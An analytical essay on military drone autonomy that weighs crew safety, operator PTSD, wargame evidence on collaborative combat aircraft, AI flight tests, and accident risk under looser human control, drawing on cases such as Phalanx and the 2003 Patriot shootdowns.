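In November 2026 Ukraine announced that it had hit four Russian drone control posts in one day (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it struck four Russian drone control posts in a day*). One post was near Oleshky, a few miles from Ukrainian positions. That month Ukrainian forces also struck a Rubicon base in the occupied city of Berdyansk. *Ukrainian forces strike elite Russian 'Rubicon' drone unit in occupied territory* (Hyatt, 2026) places the city 66 miles behind the front. *Ukraine Hits the COMMAND Network Behind Russia’s Drone Attacks* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) describes footage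 of more than ten strikes on the base's buildings. Ukrainian officials said the attack hit a ground control station and killed or wounded instructors, but the extent of the damage is unverified.

These accounts come mostly from one side in the war, which has reason to exaggerate its success. They are still good evidence that both armies consider drone crews worth finding, and that 66 miles is not a safe distance. But they don't give a loss rate, and without one nobody can say how much safer a drone pilot is than an infantryman, or put a reliable figure for ground crews into the model.

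The way a crew controls its drone changes how exposed it is. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable behind it that carries video and commands in place of a radio link. An enemy can't jam the link or take a bearing on it to find the crew, but the cable limits the drone's range and can lead a search party back to the launch site. The crew becomes harder to find without giving up any control. Kulish describes how Rubicon used such drones to cut Ukraine's main supply route into the Russian region of Kursk, and reports that one flew over central Kharkiv on 1 December 2026.

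A satellite or internet link lets the pilot be hundreds of miles away, which is much safer. Someone still has to prepare and launch the drone near the front, so the danger shifts to the launch team. The enemy may also be able to jam the satellite terminal on the drone.

In the simplest form of onboard guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen and software steers the drone for the last few hundred yards. The attack can then still succeed if jamming or the horizon cuts the link near the end. This does little to protect the pilot, who has already spent most of the flight at the controls. A drone flying at 60 miles an hour needs nine minutes to cover nine miles, and during that time the crew must stay in place and, if it uses radio, keep transmitting.

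The crew would gain far more if the software could fly the whole route, because they could launch the drone and leave before the enemy worked out where it came from. This is probably the clearest case in Ukraine for loosening control to protect operators. Launching and leaving works best with one-way drones, because a crew that wants its drone back has to collect it somewhere.

### Psychological harm to remote crews

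In the model, a Reaper crew in Nevada has an expected loss of zero, but remote crews may watch a person for days, help kill that person and then study the bodies on a high-definition screen. Some develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people relive a traumatic event, avoid reminders of it and stay constantly on guard.

Estimates of how many operators have PTSD symptoms depend on whom researchers count and how. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2019) covers 715 people in the US Air Force's remotely piloted aircraft units, all of whom had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time through their work. It found that 6.15% of them met the symptom criteria for PTSD. Estimates of combat-related PTSD in military personnel generally range from 4% to 17%, so this rate is towards the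 low end but not negligible.

Medical records give a lower figure. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, followed 678,548 enlisted soldiers who served between 2012 and 2014, including 2,856 drone operators. Doctors diagnosed PTSD in 3.26% of the operators and 6.87% of the others. The operators were younger on average, and a larger share had never been in combat. After adjusting for such differences, Nelson and colleagues found that the rate of new diagnoses was 34% lower among operators than among other soldiers.

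The comparison is large and adjusts for many differences, so it is fairly strong evidence that Army drone operators were not diagnosed more often than their colleagues. It is weaker evidence about how many were ill. The operators were also 35% less likely to take a PTSD screening questionnaire, after similar adjustment, which could mean fewer had symptoms or fewer asked for help. Among soldiers who took it, the operators' adjusted scores did not differ significantly from the others'. The researchers observed each person for only about two and a half years on average, so they would have missed problems that appeared later.

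Air Force medical records for 2003 to 2019 suggest that the risk of PTSD varies by job within the crew. Remote pilots had fewer PTSD diagnoses than people in other Air Force occupations, but the sensor operators and intelligence coordinators who work with them had an adjusted rate 32% higher than people in other occupations. A pilot with a mental health diagnosis loses flying status until they recover and get a waiver, so pilots have a strong reason not to report symptoms.

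Stigma may discourage reporting too. When the Pentagon created a medal for drone operators in 2013, troops called it the "Nintendo Medal", according to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026). *A Playstation Mentality to Killing* (Molenkamp, Weerdesteijn and Smeulers, 2025) examined this problem through interviews with 11 people from the United States, the Netherlands and Israel, chosen for their knowledge of the subject. The interviews can help explain why official rates may be too low, though 11 people are too few to estimate a rate. Congress has since ordered the Pentagon to study the mental health effects of flying drones in combat.

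PTSD is only part of the harm. The Hospitalist reports a study in which 2.9% of drone operators had PTSD but 45.7% had at least one psychological symptom, such as anxiety, poor sleep or drinking. In an Air Force survey of more than 800 people between 2009 and 2011, 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high operational stress. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the researchers linked this stress more often to long, erratic schedules than to combat.

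Whether looser control would help depends on which of these causes it removes. No study here compares crews under tight and loose control, so any answer is a prediction. Long hours are the most promising cause to tackle. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019) reports that people in the 2019 study who worked 51 hours or more a week had greater odds of meeting the PTSD criteria. A drone that needs less attention could allow shorter shifts, but only if commanders don't use the time saved to give each operator more drones.

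The same study found that the odds rose with the number of events in which bystanders died. With looser control, operators might watch fewer strikes live, though someone would still have to examine the damage afterwards. If one person supervises four drones instead of one and watches half of each drone's strikes, that person sees twice as many strikes as before.

A sense of shared responsibility for a bystander's death was another predictor. Under looser control, an operator who didn't choose the target may feel less guilty, but one who set the drone's goal and limits and then couldn't stop it from attacking the wrong people might feel worse. Looser control may not make the work much easier either. The Hospitalist lists long periods of intense vigilance among the conditions linked to PTSD and burnout, and an operator watching several drones for mistakes still needs that vigilance.

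## Does greater danger call for looser control? The argument premise by premise

Keeping people safe and loosening control are separate decisions, as the Reaper's distant crews show, but the case for autonomous combat aircraft tends to treat them as one. Supporters seldom spell out the reasoning, which needs five premises:

1. Danger to crews rises inside defended airspace.
2. Machines can replace people there.
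3. Commanders can't rely on close control there.
4. Machines can do the task without it.
5. The mistakes they make there are tolerable.

The conclusion is that control should loosen as danger rises. Premises 1 and 2 are reasons to send a machine, but not to loosen control over it. Premise 3 is a reason not to depend on close control. But unless premises 4 and 5 are also true, it might be more sensible to fire a long-range missile from outside the defences or call off the mission.

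### Sending machines instead of crews

In November 2022 Maj. Gen. R. Scott Jobe, then in charge of planning at Air Combat Command, said that an air battle can force a pilot to decide whether to survive. He told reporters this was "not a very good position to put a human American pilot into" (The War Zone, *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say*).

Forecasts of danger can be wrong, however. Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman (2024) note in *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* that some analysts expected Iraq's air defences to inflict major losses in 1991, but stealth aircraft, guided weapons and better information kept losses low. They argue that China has since built defences against those advantages, so the earlier success is a poor guide to a war over Taiwan.

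A better objection is that crews outside defended airspace are in danger too. Gunzinger and colleagues expect long-range Chinese missiles to keep American radar aircraft and tankers about 700 to 900 miles from the Taiwan Strait, and other missiles to hit airbases. Moving a crew back reduces the danger but doesn't end it. Premise 1 is still true as a comparison, at least until the defences have been weakened.

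The same report describes a wargame that the Mitchell Institute held in July 2023 to explore how CCAs could help in such a war. The players were pilots, other operators, technologists and engineers from the Air Force and the defence industry. Three "blue" teams planned American air operations against a Chinese attack on Taiwan in 2030, first for two days and then for the next two weeks. Specialists on China played the opposing "red" team. Defense One's *Robot wingmen vs. China* (2024) calls it a tabletop exercise, meaning the players made plans and did not fly simulators.

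Each team had a different job and could use existing aircraft and ten imaginary CCA designs, priced from about $2 million to more than $40 million. The organisers told the teams to assume that jamming would badly disrupt long-distance radio near the Taiwan Strait.

- **Clearing the way for strike aircraft.** This team first sent 110 small, expendable CCAs with two missiles each, and 30 larger ones for jamming and relaying messages. Some of the small ones flew like formations of crewed fighters so that the defenders would reveal their positions and waste missiles. Others waited for Chinese radar aircraft. Then came four F-22s with eight reusable CCAs, and eight F-35s with sixteen.
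- **Protecting American radar aircraft and tankers.** This team used a first wave of CCAs to provoke the defences and find their most important parts. It timed the second wave, which included crewed fighters, to arrive when the Chinese aircraft that had responded were low on fuel.
- **Attacking warships' air defences.** Reapers tracked the ships from outside missile range, and jamming CCAs provoked the ships into using their radars. Other CCAs and F-35s then attacked from several directions.

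Gunzinger and colleagues think the most important insight from the game was the use of CCAs to disrupt and then suppress the defences. The teams had expected severe losses among aircraft attacking intact defences, so they shifted much of that risk to the drones. Participants said the drones made China use up many missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargames Show CCA Could Have Huge Influence in a Pacific War*.

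That is useful evidence of how experienced people would use CCAs that worked as promised, but weak evidence that CCAs would save pilots. The report gives no losses for either side, so it provides no figures for the earlier model of crew losses, and it describes no team that played without CCAs. The players also came from the service that wanted the aircraft and the industry that hoped to build them. The red team partly checked their optimism, but it couldn't test whether the imaginary aircraft would work.

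Another doubt is whether the Air Force will have enough drones of the right kind. The teams requested 562 CCAs for the first two days, more than the 500 the Air Force now plans to have by 2032. Of these, 402 were the small, expendable type, priced at $2 million to $15 million each. Losing them all would cost between $0.8 billion and $6 billion. The FQ-42 and FQ-44 are closer to the reusable aircraft that the teams preferred later, when the defences were weaker. The Air Force is therefore not yet buying large numbers of the kind of drone that faced most of the early danger in the game.

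"Replace" also overstates what happened in the game. The players agreed unanimously that CCAs would not reduce the number of modern fighters the Air Force needs, and crewed fighters still entered defended airspace in the later waves. The plans also put other people in danger. Special operations troops were to launch some CCAs from remote islands, and the team protecting the radar aircraft recognised that many small sites need more people than a few large bases. The red team planned massive attacks on those sites. *Logistics While Under Attack Key to a CCA Force Design* (2025) describes the Mitchell Institute's next CCA exercise, which focused on logistics under attack.

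Premise 2 is still plausible for the first wave, which would face the strongest defences. But a fair count of the lives saved would have to subtract any extra deaths among the people who launch and supply the drones.

### How much control can survive jamming?

The case for premise 3 is strongest for drones like the Reaper. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, keeping one such drone on patrol around the clock takes about 200 people and a continuous, high-bandwidth link. If the link fails, the drone may fly in a triangle until it runs low on fuel and returns home.

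Some of the wargame's players warned against assuming that all links would fail. They thought reliable links with a 50-mile range would probably be enough for most CCAs, provided one or two in each group carried longer-range radios. In the team clearing the way for strike aircraft, people were to review the CCAs' sensor findings before authorizing an attack. The report calls this on-the-loop supervision, but by the usual definition those people were in the loop for the attack.

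In a similar game in 2022, the players wanted CCAs to have the highest possible level of autonomy, but in 2023 most wanted "just enough" for the mission.

Even short links can fail, and someone or something must stay close enough to use them. The team protecting the radar aircraft worried that if every decision needed a person, an enemy could make CCAs much less useful by cutting them off for a while. Gunzinger and colleagues want a policy that lets CCAs attack some validated targets without a person in the loop, and they compare this to cruise missiles that find their own aim points. Some players likened an autonomous CCA to an air-to-air missile with a booster. That comparison is weaker for a CCA that waits in an area for an hour, because more can change in that time than during a missile's short flight.

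Premise 3 therefore justifies preparing for interruptions and loosening control while they last, but not giving up a working link. A CCA that loses contact for five minutes has to manage alone for only those five minutes, which is much less demanding than fighting alone for a whole mission.

### Can machines do the task alone?

Four Air Force officers make the most detailed case against premise 4. In *Ready, Fire, Aim*, Browne, Harp and colleagues (2025) support using AI to help people in combat, but they object to planning the future force around aircraft that can do a fighter pilot's job at the front. They give three reasons, which they regard as limits of the technology that money and time won't necessarily overcome.

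The first is perception. A pilot has to work out what is happening from conflicting sources. A display may show a friendly aircraft as an enemy, an aircraft where there is none, or empty sky where there is one. An experienced pilot can notice that the information is unreliable, look for more, and act cautiously in the meantime. Browne and colleagues doubt that current AI can do this, and they think adding more drones with the same weakness won't help.

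They criticize DARPA's best-known experiments for avoiding the problem. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. But the program knew its opponent's exact position, speed and direction, and the pilot didn't. The trials belonged to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which then put AI in control of the X-62, a modified F-16. In 2023, ACE held the first in-air dogfight between an AI and a human pilot, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025).

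Frank Kendall flew in the X-62 in 2024 and said the AI had "roughly an even fight" with an experienced pilot. Browne and colleagues point out that the opposing aircraft was continuously transmitting accurate information about itself, and that the AI controlled only certain parts of the flight. An Air Force press release had said that nobody aboard touched the controls during the whole flight. The Air Force corrected it after the officers asked about it.

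Their second reason is a lack of data. AI systems often do badly in conditions that differ from their training. The officers cite a breast cancer detection system whose accuracy dropped from 93% to 70% when researchers tried it at another hospital. Air combat is rare, so there are few real examples to train on. By the officers' count, the last two times American pilots shot down crewed fighters were in 1999 and 2017. Simulations can supply more examples, but only of things their designers know about, and an enemy will try to keep new weapons and tactics secret until a war.

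The third is deliberate deception. Small stickers made an image-recognition system mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Subtle changes to radar images made other systems misidentify vehicles such as tanks up to 64% of the time. US Marines got past a DARPA surveillance system by hiding in a cardboard box, doing somersaults and pretending to be trees. A system may report high confidence in such a mistake, so a person who sees only its report has no warning.

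These problems are serious for an aircraft that has to decide what to attack but matter much less for a decoy. A drone that imitates a fighter doesn't need an accurate picture of the battle if its flight path is convincing enough to make the enemy fire. The officers are right that more sensors don't guarantee a better picture, but many of the wargame's drones were meant to draw enemy fire.

The examples also don't show how AI compares with a pilot facing the same deception. People make mistakes of this kind too, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. System failures between 2017 and 2024 also can't establish that the limits are close to insurmountable.

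### Keeping a pilot nearby

One response to these weaknesses is "tethering", in which a pilot supervises the drones from a nearby aircraft. Browne and colleagues describe a sharp change in Air Force thinking. In early 2023 its leaders wanted CCAs that could work "untethered". By late 2024 Kendall said the CCAs had to be under tight control with line-of-sight links, and would return to base by default if they lost contact.

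The officers reject tethering as a basis for the future force because it gives up the independence that was the reason for building autonomous aircraft, and because it makes a pilot supervise unreliable machines during work that is already extremely demanding. They also ask how many of the studies behind the Air Force's plans assumed untethered drones, or drones with perfect information.

Their most important point for operator safety is that tethering makes the pilot a better target. Suppose one pilot controls six CCAs that go home if they lose contact. An enemy who shoots down the pilot removes seven aircraft from the battle, whereas shooting down an independent drone removes only one. The drones are supposed to reduce the danger to the pilot, but tethering more of them increases it.

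Rules that let another pilot or a radar aircraft take over the drones, or let the drones finish a limited task alone, could weaken the enemy's incentive to shoot down the first pilot. Tethering can also help with perception, because the pilot may recognise a mistake the software has missed. But tethering can't support the full argument for looser control, because it keeps a person close to the danger and making decisions.

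### Later tests and the self-driving comparison

Tests since the article appeared have answered part of the objection about perception. In April 2026, AI software on the X-62 used data from a real infrared sensor to intercept other aircraft. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The target was a T-38 training jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*).

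This is a clear advance on a dogfight in which the opponent transmits its position. But finding a T-38 over a test range is still much easier than telling enemies from friends in a crowded battle. The intercepts show that software can turn sensor data into manoeuvres but provide little evidence about deception.

In July DARPA (2026) announced that AI was flying a standard F-16 with added equipment and a pilot aboard who can switch between human and AI control. The aircraft is one of a group DARPA will use in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme (AIR), the successor to ACE. AIR deals with fights between several aircraft beyond visual range, where pilots depend on sensors to know who is there. Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform and how far people could trust it in the confusion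 of war. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights within visual range as routine for AI and longer-range combat as the next step.

The CCA flights of 2026 also weaken the officers' complaint that the Air Force was skipping the basics, though a person still decided whether to launch each missile.

Browne and colleagues also cited self-driving cars, which they said struggle even on well-mapped streets with predictable rules, as a reason to doubt that AI could cope with air combat. They wrote that companies such as Waymo had yet to deploy fully autonomous vehicles successfully.

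The claim that autonomy stalls outside controlled tests was out of date by the time the article appeared in summer 2025. Waymo was already giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, and it added freeways that November. Its own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving and found about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. Other companies did worse, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024.

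Waymo's success is better evidence for autonomous flight over familiar territory than for autonomous attacks on a new enemy. Waymo maps its cities in advance, collects data on the same streets its cars will use, and has staff who can help when a car's software can't determine what to do. The car can usually stop until they respond. An air force can't practise in the enemy's airspace before a war, its jets can't stop in flight, and the enemy is trying to fool them.

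Premise 4 is most convincing for decoys and for flying a route, and it is becoming more convincing for intercepting an aircraft that a person has already identified. It remains unproven for choosing whom to attack in a confused battle.

### Are the mistakes tolerable?

A CCA's mistakes can endanger civilians and the crews who rely on its reports, as well as the CCA itself. Premise 5 seems obvious if we consider only mistakes like flying into a missile, where the Air Force loses a machine it was prepared to lose.

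A broader objection is that drones make it too easy to use force. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps describe this as moral hazard, a term from insurance for taking more risks because someone else bears the losses. Leaders who don't expect their own troops to die may start fights they would otherwise avoid.

The philosopher Bradley Strawser gives the best-known reply to objections of this kind, arguing that commanders have a duty not to expose their people to danger without a good reason. Body armour and long-range missiles also make fighting safer for one side, and few people would take them away to make leaders more cautious. If leaders go to war too readily, putting limits on that decision would be better than using pilots' lives as a deterrent.

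Drones may also make some crises less dangerous. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames with military officers, who responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. President Trump's decision not to retaliate when Iran shot down a drone in 2019 fits this pattern. Leaders could both send drones more readily and react more calmly when they lose one. Moral hazard is probably most serious for small raids and reconnaissance flights. It is less likely to influence a decision to go to war with China, because such a war would bring enormous losses whether or not the leading aircraft had pilots.

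This objection mainly concerns the absence of a crew. A Reaper under tight control creates the same temptation as a CCA that flies alone. Looser control may add to that temptation by letting one person send more drones.

The sociologist Martin Shaw's idea of "risk-transfer war" is more directly relevant to control. He argued that Western governments protect their own troops by fighting in ways that shift danger to civilians. NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo and Serbia is a common example. Its aircraft mostly stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences, and no NATO pilot died in combat. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths. In one attack, pilots mistook a refugee convoy near Djakovica for military vehicles and killed about 70 people.

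Many of those deaths resulted from poor choices of target or weapon, rather than from the height of the aircraft. But the convoy shows how distance that protects a pilot can make it harder to see who is below. Loose control can create the same problem even when a drone is close to the convoy, because nobody may be able to look through its camera.

Supporters can reply that a drone may reduce the danger to civilians. It can fly lower than a commander would send a pilot, take a second look and hold fire even when someone is shooting at it. These advantages are real, but they depend on software that can recognise a refugee convoy or a link that lets a person see it. A drone with neither can reduce that danger only by not attacking, which makes the mission more likely to fail.

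Premise 5 is therefore reasonable for decoys, jammers and unarmed scouts, as long as crews don't depend too heavily on what these systems report. It is much weaker for armed aircraft near civilians. The Air Force accepts the argument for sending CCAs into danger but not for loosening control over firing, the act that could do the most harm. Jobe said in 2022 that he would not "have this robot go out and just start shooting things", and the service still requires a person to decide whether to fire.

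### A machine that overrides the pilot

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is a difficult case for the argument. When the system acts, the pilot is in extreme danger and control is very loose. But the pilot is aboard, there need not be any enemy jamming, and the aircraft has not been sent in place of a person.

Control is loose because the pilot may have only a moment to react and may be unable to. Pilots can pass out in hard turns, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they don't notice the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of such deaths. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16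 pilot deaths.

The laboratory credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. These figures come from organisations that developed the system, but each save is a specific event in which an aircraft was about to crash and didn't, so the figures are better evidence of lives saved than anything yet available for CCAs. The F-35 also received the system in 2019.

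The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system works partly because its task avoids the problems that Browne and colleagues identify. Maps show where the ground is, engineers know how an F-16 climbs, and the hazard is terrain rather than an enemy who might try to deceive the system. The designers also limited what the system may do. According to Air Combat Command, it should take over only when necessary to prevent a collision, and Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it. A false alarm would interrupt the pilot's work for a few seconds, which could matter in a fight but is usually worth accepting to avoid a crash.

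### Phalanx and the last mile

Phalanx, a gun that protects warships from missiles, is a harder case because it is a weapon. Its radars search for approaching objects, and in automatic mode it selects a target, fires up to 75 rounds a second and checks whether the target is still coming. A missile travelling at 1,000 feet a second covers the last mile in about five seconds. A sailor who had to study each target and approve each burst might not finish in time.

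The Phalanx gun protects the crew around it, so the people at risk can't leave. Premise 2 is false for Phalanx, and premise 3 is irrelevant because the operators are on the same ship. The case for loose control comes from the speed of the threat. In January 2024 the US destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile from Yemen that had come within about a mile. In 1987 the frigate *Stark* had its Phalanx in standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors.

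Mistakes near people are harder to tolerate. In 1991 the frigate *Jarrett*'s Phalanx fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse an incoming missile, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*. During an exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target after an officer gave the order to fire too early. Both crew members ejected safely. Phalanx does not identify friendly aircraft, so its operators have to decide when it is safe to switch on automatic fire. They control that decision closely and leave individual shots to the machine.

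In bomb disposal, the reverse case, the robot works where a person could easily die, yet its operator usually steers it by hand. The operator can stay a few hundred feet away with a good link, and there is often time to stop and think. The danger is a good reason to send the robot, but it would be a reason to let the robot choose which wire to cut only if the link were about to fail or the bomb were about to explode, and if the robot were likely to choose correctly.

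## How looser supervision changes the risk of accidents and fratricide

A bomb-disposal operator can stop a robot as soon as it does something wrong, because the robot moves only on command. A pilot who has given a drone a goal and then lost contact may not learn of a mistake until the drone returns. That delay gives a small fault more time to cause an accident or fratricide, the mistaken killing or wounding of one's own or allied forces.

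### Slack

In *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling leaves so little slack between steps that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow was describing coupling between the parts of a system, while the military term refers to coupling between a person and a machine.

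The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security retells from Perrow's book in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). Moisture from a leaking seal caused two cooling pumps to shut down. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. The reactor shut itself down, and as the pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck open. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one.

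Loosening control over a machine, in the military sense, can remove this kind of slack and make the whole system tight in Perrow's sense. Suppose a CCA needs a pilot's approval to fire, and getting it takes 20 seconds. The delay slows the attack, but it also gives the pilot time to remember that a friendly aircraft is due in the area. If the software can fire without approval, a wrong identification leads straight to a launch.

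Looser supervision doesn't always make accidents more likely. A pause for human approval helps only if the person has the time and information to use it, and waiting for a busy pilot can cause an accident if the drone needs to avoid a missile. Commanders can also restore some slack in other ways, such as giving each drone a smaller area or fewer weapons.

### Damage before correction

Scharre measures the danger by "damage potential", the harm a system could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. This depends on the weapon, the surroundings, how fast the system acts, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. He compares four weapons that attack radars. All four could use the same sensor and software, and so could make the same mistake.

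| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Time in the air | Likely damage if it mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person, before launch | About 4½ minutes | One wrong target, close to the intended one |
| Harpy, which circles until it finds a radar and crashes into it | The weapon | Over 2½ hours | One wrong target, anywhere in a wide area |
| Imagined drone that asks before each strike | A person, from what the drone finds | Many hours | One wrong target before the person stops further strikes |
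| Imagined drone that strikes without asking | The drone | 8 to 24 hours | Wrong targets until it runs out of missiles |

A person who approves each strike can stop a weapon from repeating a mistake, though they may not prevent the first one. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might make mistakes less often than people do, but he worries about how much damage follows when it makes one.

A reusable armed drone that is allowed to fire without human approval could also mistakenly start a conflict during a crisis. Launching a single-use weapon such as the Harpy is already a decision to attack, but a commander might send a reusable drone on patrol before any fighting has begun.

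The damage can also multiply across a fleet, because identical machines share the same faults. Thousands of people, by contrast, are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22s whose computers all shut down as they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had missed the fault, even though the line's location was well known.

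More testing reduces such faults but is unlikely to remove them all. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 has more than 20 million lines, so even at those lower rates it would have 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but nobody could be sure which ones.

### An illustration of runaway errors

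A simple formula shows why the time until correction matters so much:

expected errors = machines × decisions per minute × minutes until correction × error rate

Suppose ten drones each make one important decision every ten minutes, and nobody can correct them for 30 minutes. Together they make 30 decisions in that time. If each decision has a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of errors is 0.3. If the errors are independent, there is about a 26% chance of at least one error and a 4% chance of two or more.

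Now suppose all ten drones have a software fault that makes every decision wrong for the whole half hour. The expected number of errors is 30. If the decisions are about whether to fire and each drone carries two missiles, the drones would run out of missiles after 20 shots. If a person stepped in after three minutes, the expected number of errors would be three.

An average error rate can hide this danger. Software might work perfectly on 99 missions in 100, while on the other mission a shared fault makes all 30 decisions wrong. It would average 0.3 errors per mission, the same as if each decision independently had a 1% chance of being wrong. But a test programme of 50 missions would have about a 60% chance of missing the fault, and the Air Force could then install the software across the whole fleet.

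The formula treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that a person can correct every drone at once. It also counts the time until someone corrects the problem, which may be long after the radio link returns if the operator hasn't noticed the fault.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, offers evidence on these risks. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of working with the system as an engineering psychologist. Patriot has two modes: semi-automatic, in which it can't fire until an operator approves, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

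Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many kinds of aircraft fly and misidentification is more likely. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode, but changed its approach after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot faced ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception.

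The first shootdown in the invasion of Iraq happened shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, as a British Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. Their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sent the aircraft an electronic query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and launched a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

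British investigators found eight contributing factors, involving both the aircraft and the Patriot battery. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit instruments didn't show. Patriot's computer defined anti-radiation missiles broadly enough to cover types from all over the world, and the descending Tornado fitted the definition. The battery had no codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had to contact headquarters through a neighbouring battery. If the crew had waited before firing, the aircraft's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

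US Central Command put more weight on the failed IFF. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lt. Nathan White, who was returning to his aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also reported a missile. Each report made the others seem more reliable, and the command centre ordered the batteries to launch two missiles.

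Hawley describes the launch differently. After the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode without firing. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own sensor searched for the nonexistent missile and found White's aircraft.

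Both accounts may refer to the same order, since making the launchers ready had the effect of an order to fire. But they differ on whether the operators were tracking White's jet or a false signal. Hawley also reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, while Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

The Defense Science Board (2005) nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If Patriot had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on just one flight in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. Even a very low error rate can be dangerous when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

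The board blamed poor IFF, weak sharing of information between air defence systems, and a "largely automatic" way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than the war in which Patriot was being used. It called for more operator control. It also recorded a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

### Why the operators didn't stop the launches

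A person on the loop is supposed to notice the system's mistakes and stop them. But Patriot crews had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This encouraged automation bias, and a crew that questioned the computer would have been going against their training.

They also had little chance to form their own picture of events. Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who later asked the Army's researchers for help, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After hours of doing little, an operator must suddenly work out what is happening. The crew that shot down the Tornado also lacked the communications to check with other units. According to Central Command, operators in the second shootdown did have other reports, but these made them more confident in the same mistake.

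Patriot's controls also made intervention harder. Hawley writes that automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points where an operator could influence an engagement. Keeping the launchers on standby added a pause, but this worked only if everyone remembered which mode the batteries were in. An operator could still abort a missile in flight if they realised in time that something was wrong.

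Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. After 1991 the Army cut the training and experience of its Patriot crews, although Hawley warned of the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper. The Army later added more checks before firing and taught crews to question the computer, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. DSIAC adds that the Army has continued to judge Patriot units' readiness by maintenance and equipment replacement. For CCAs, DSIAC proposes that commanders also rate the data the software relies on.

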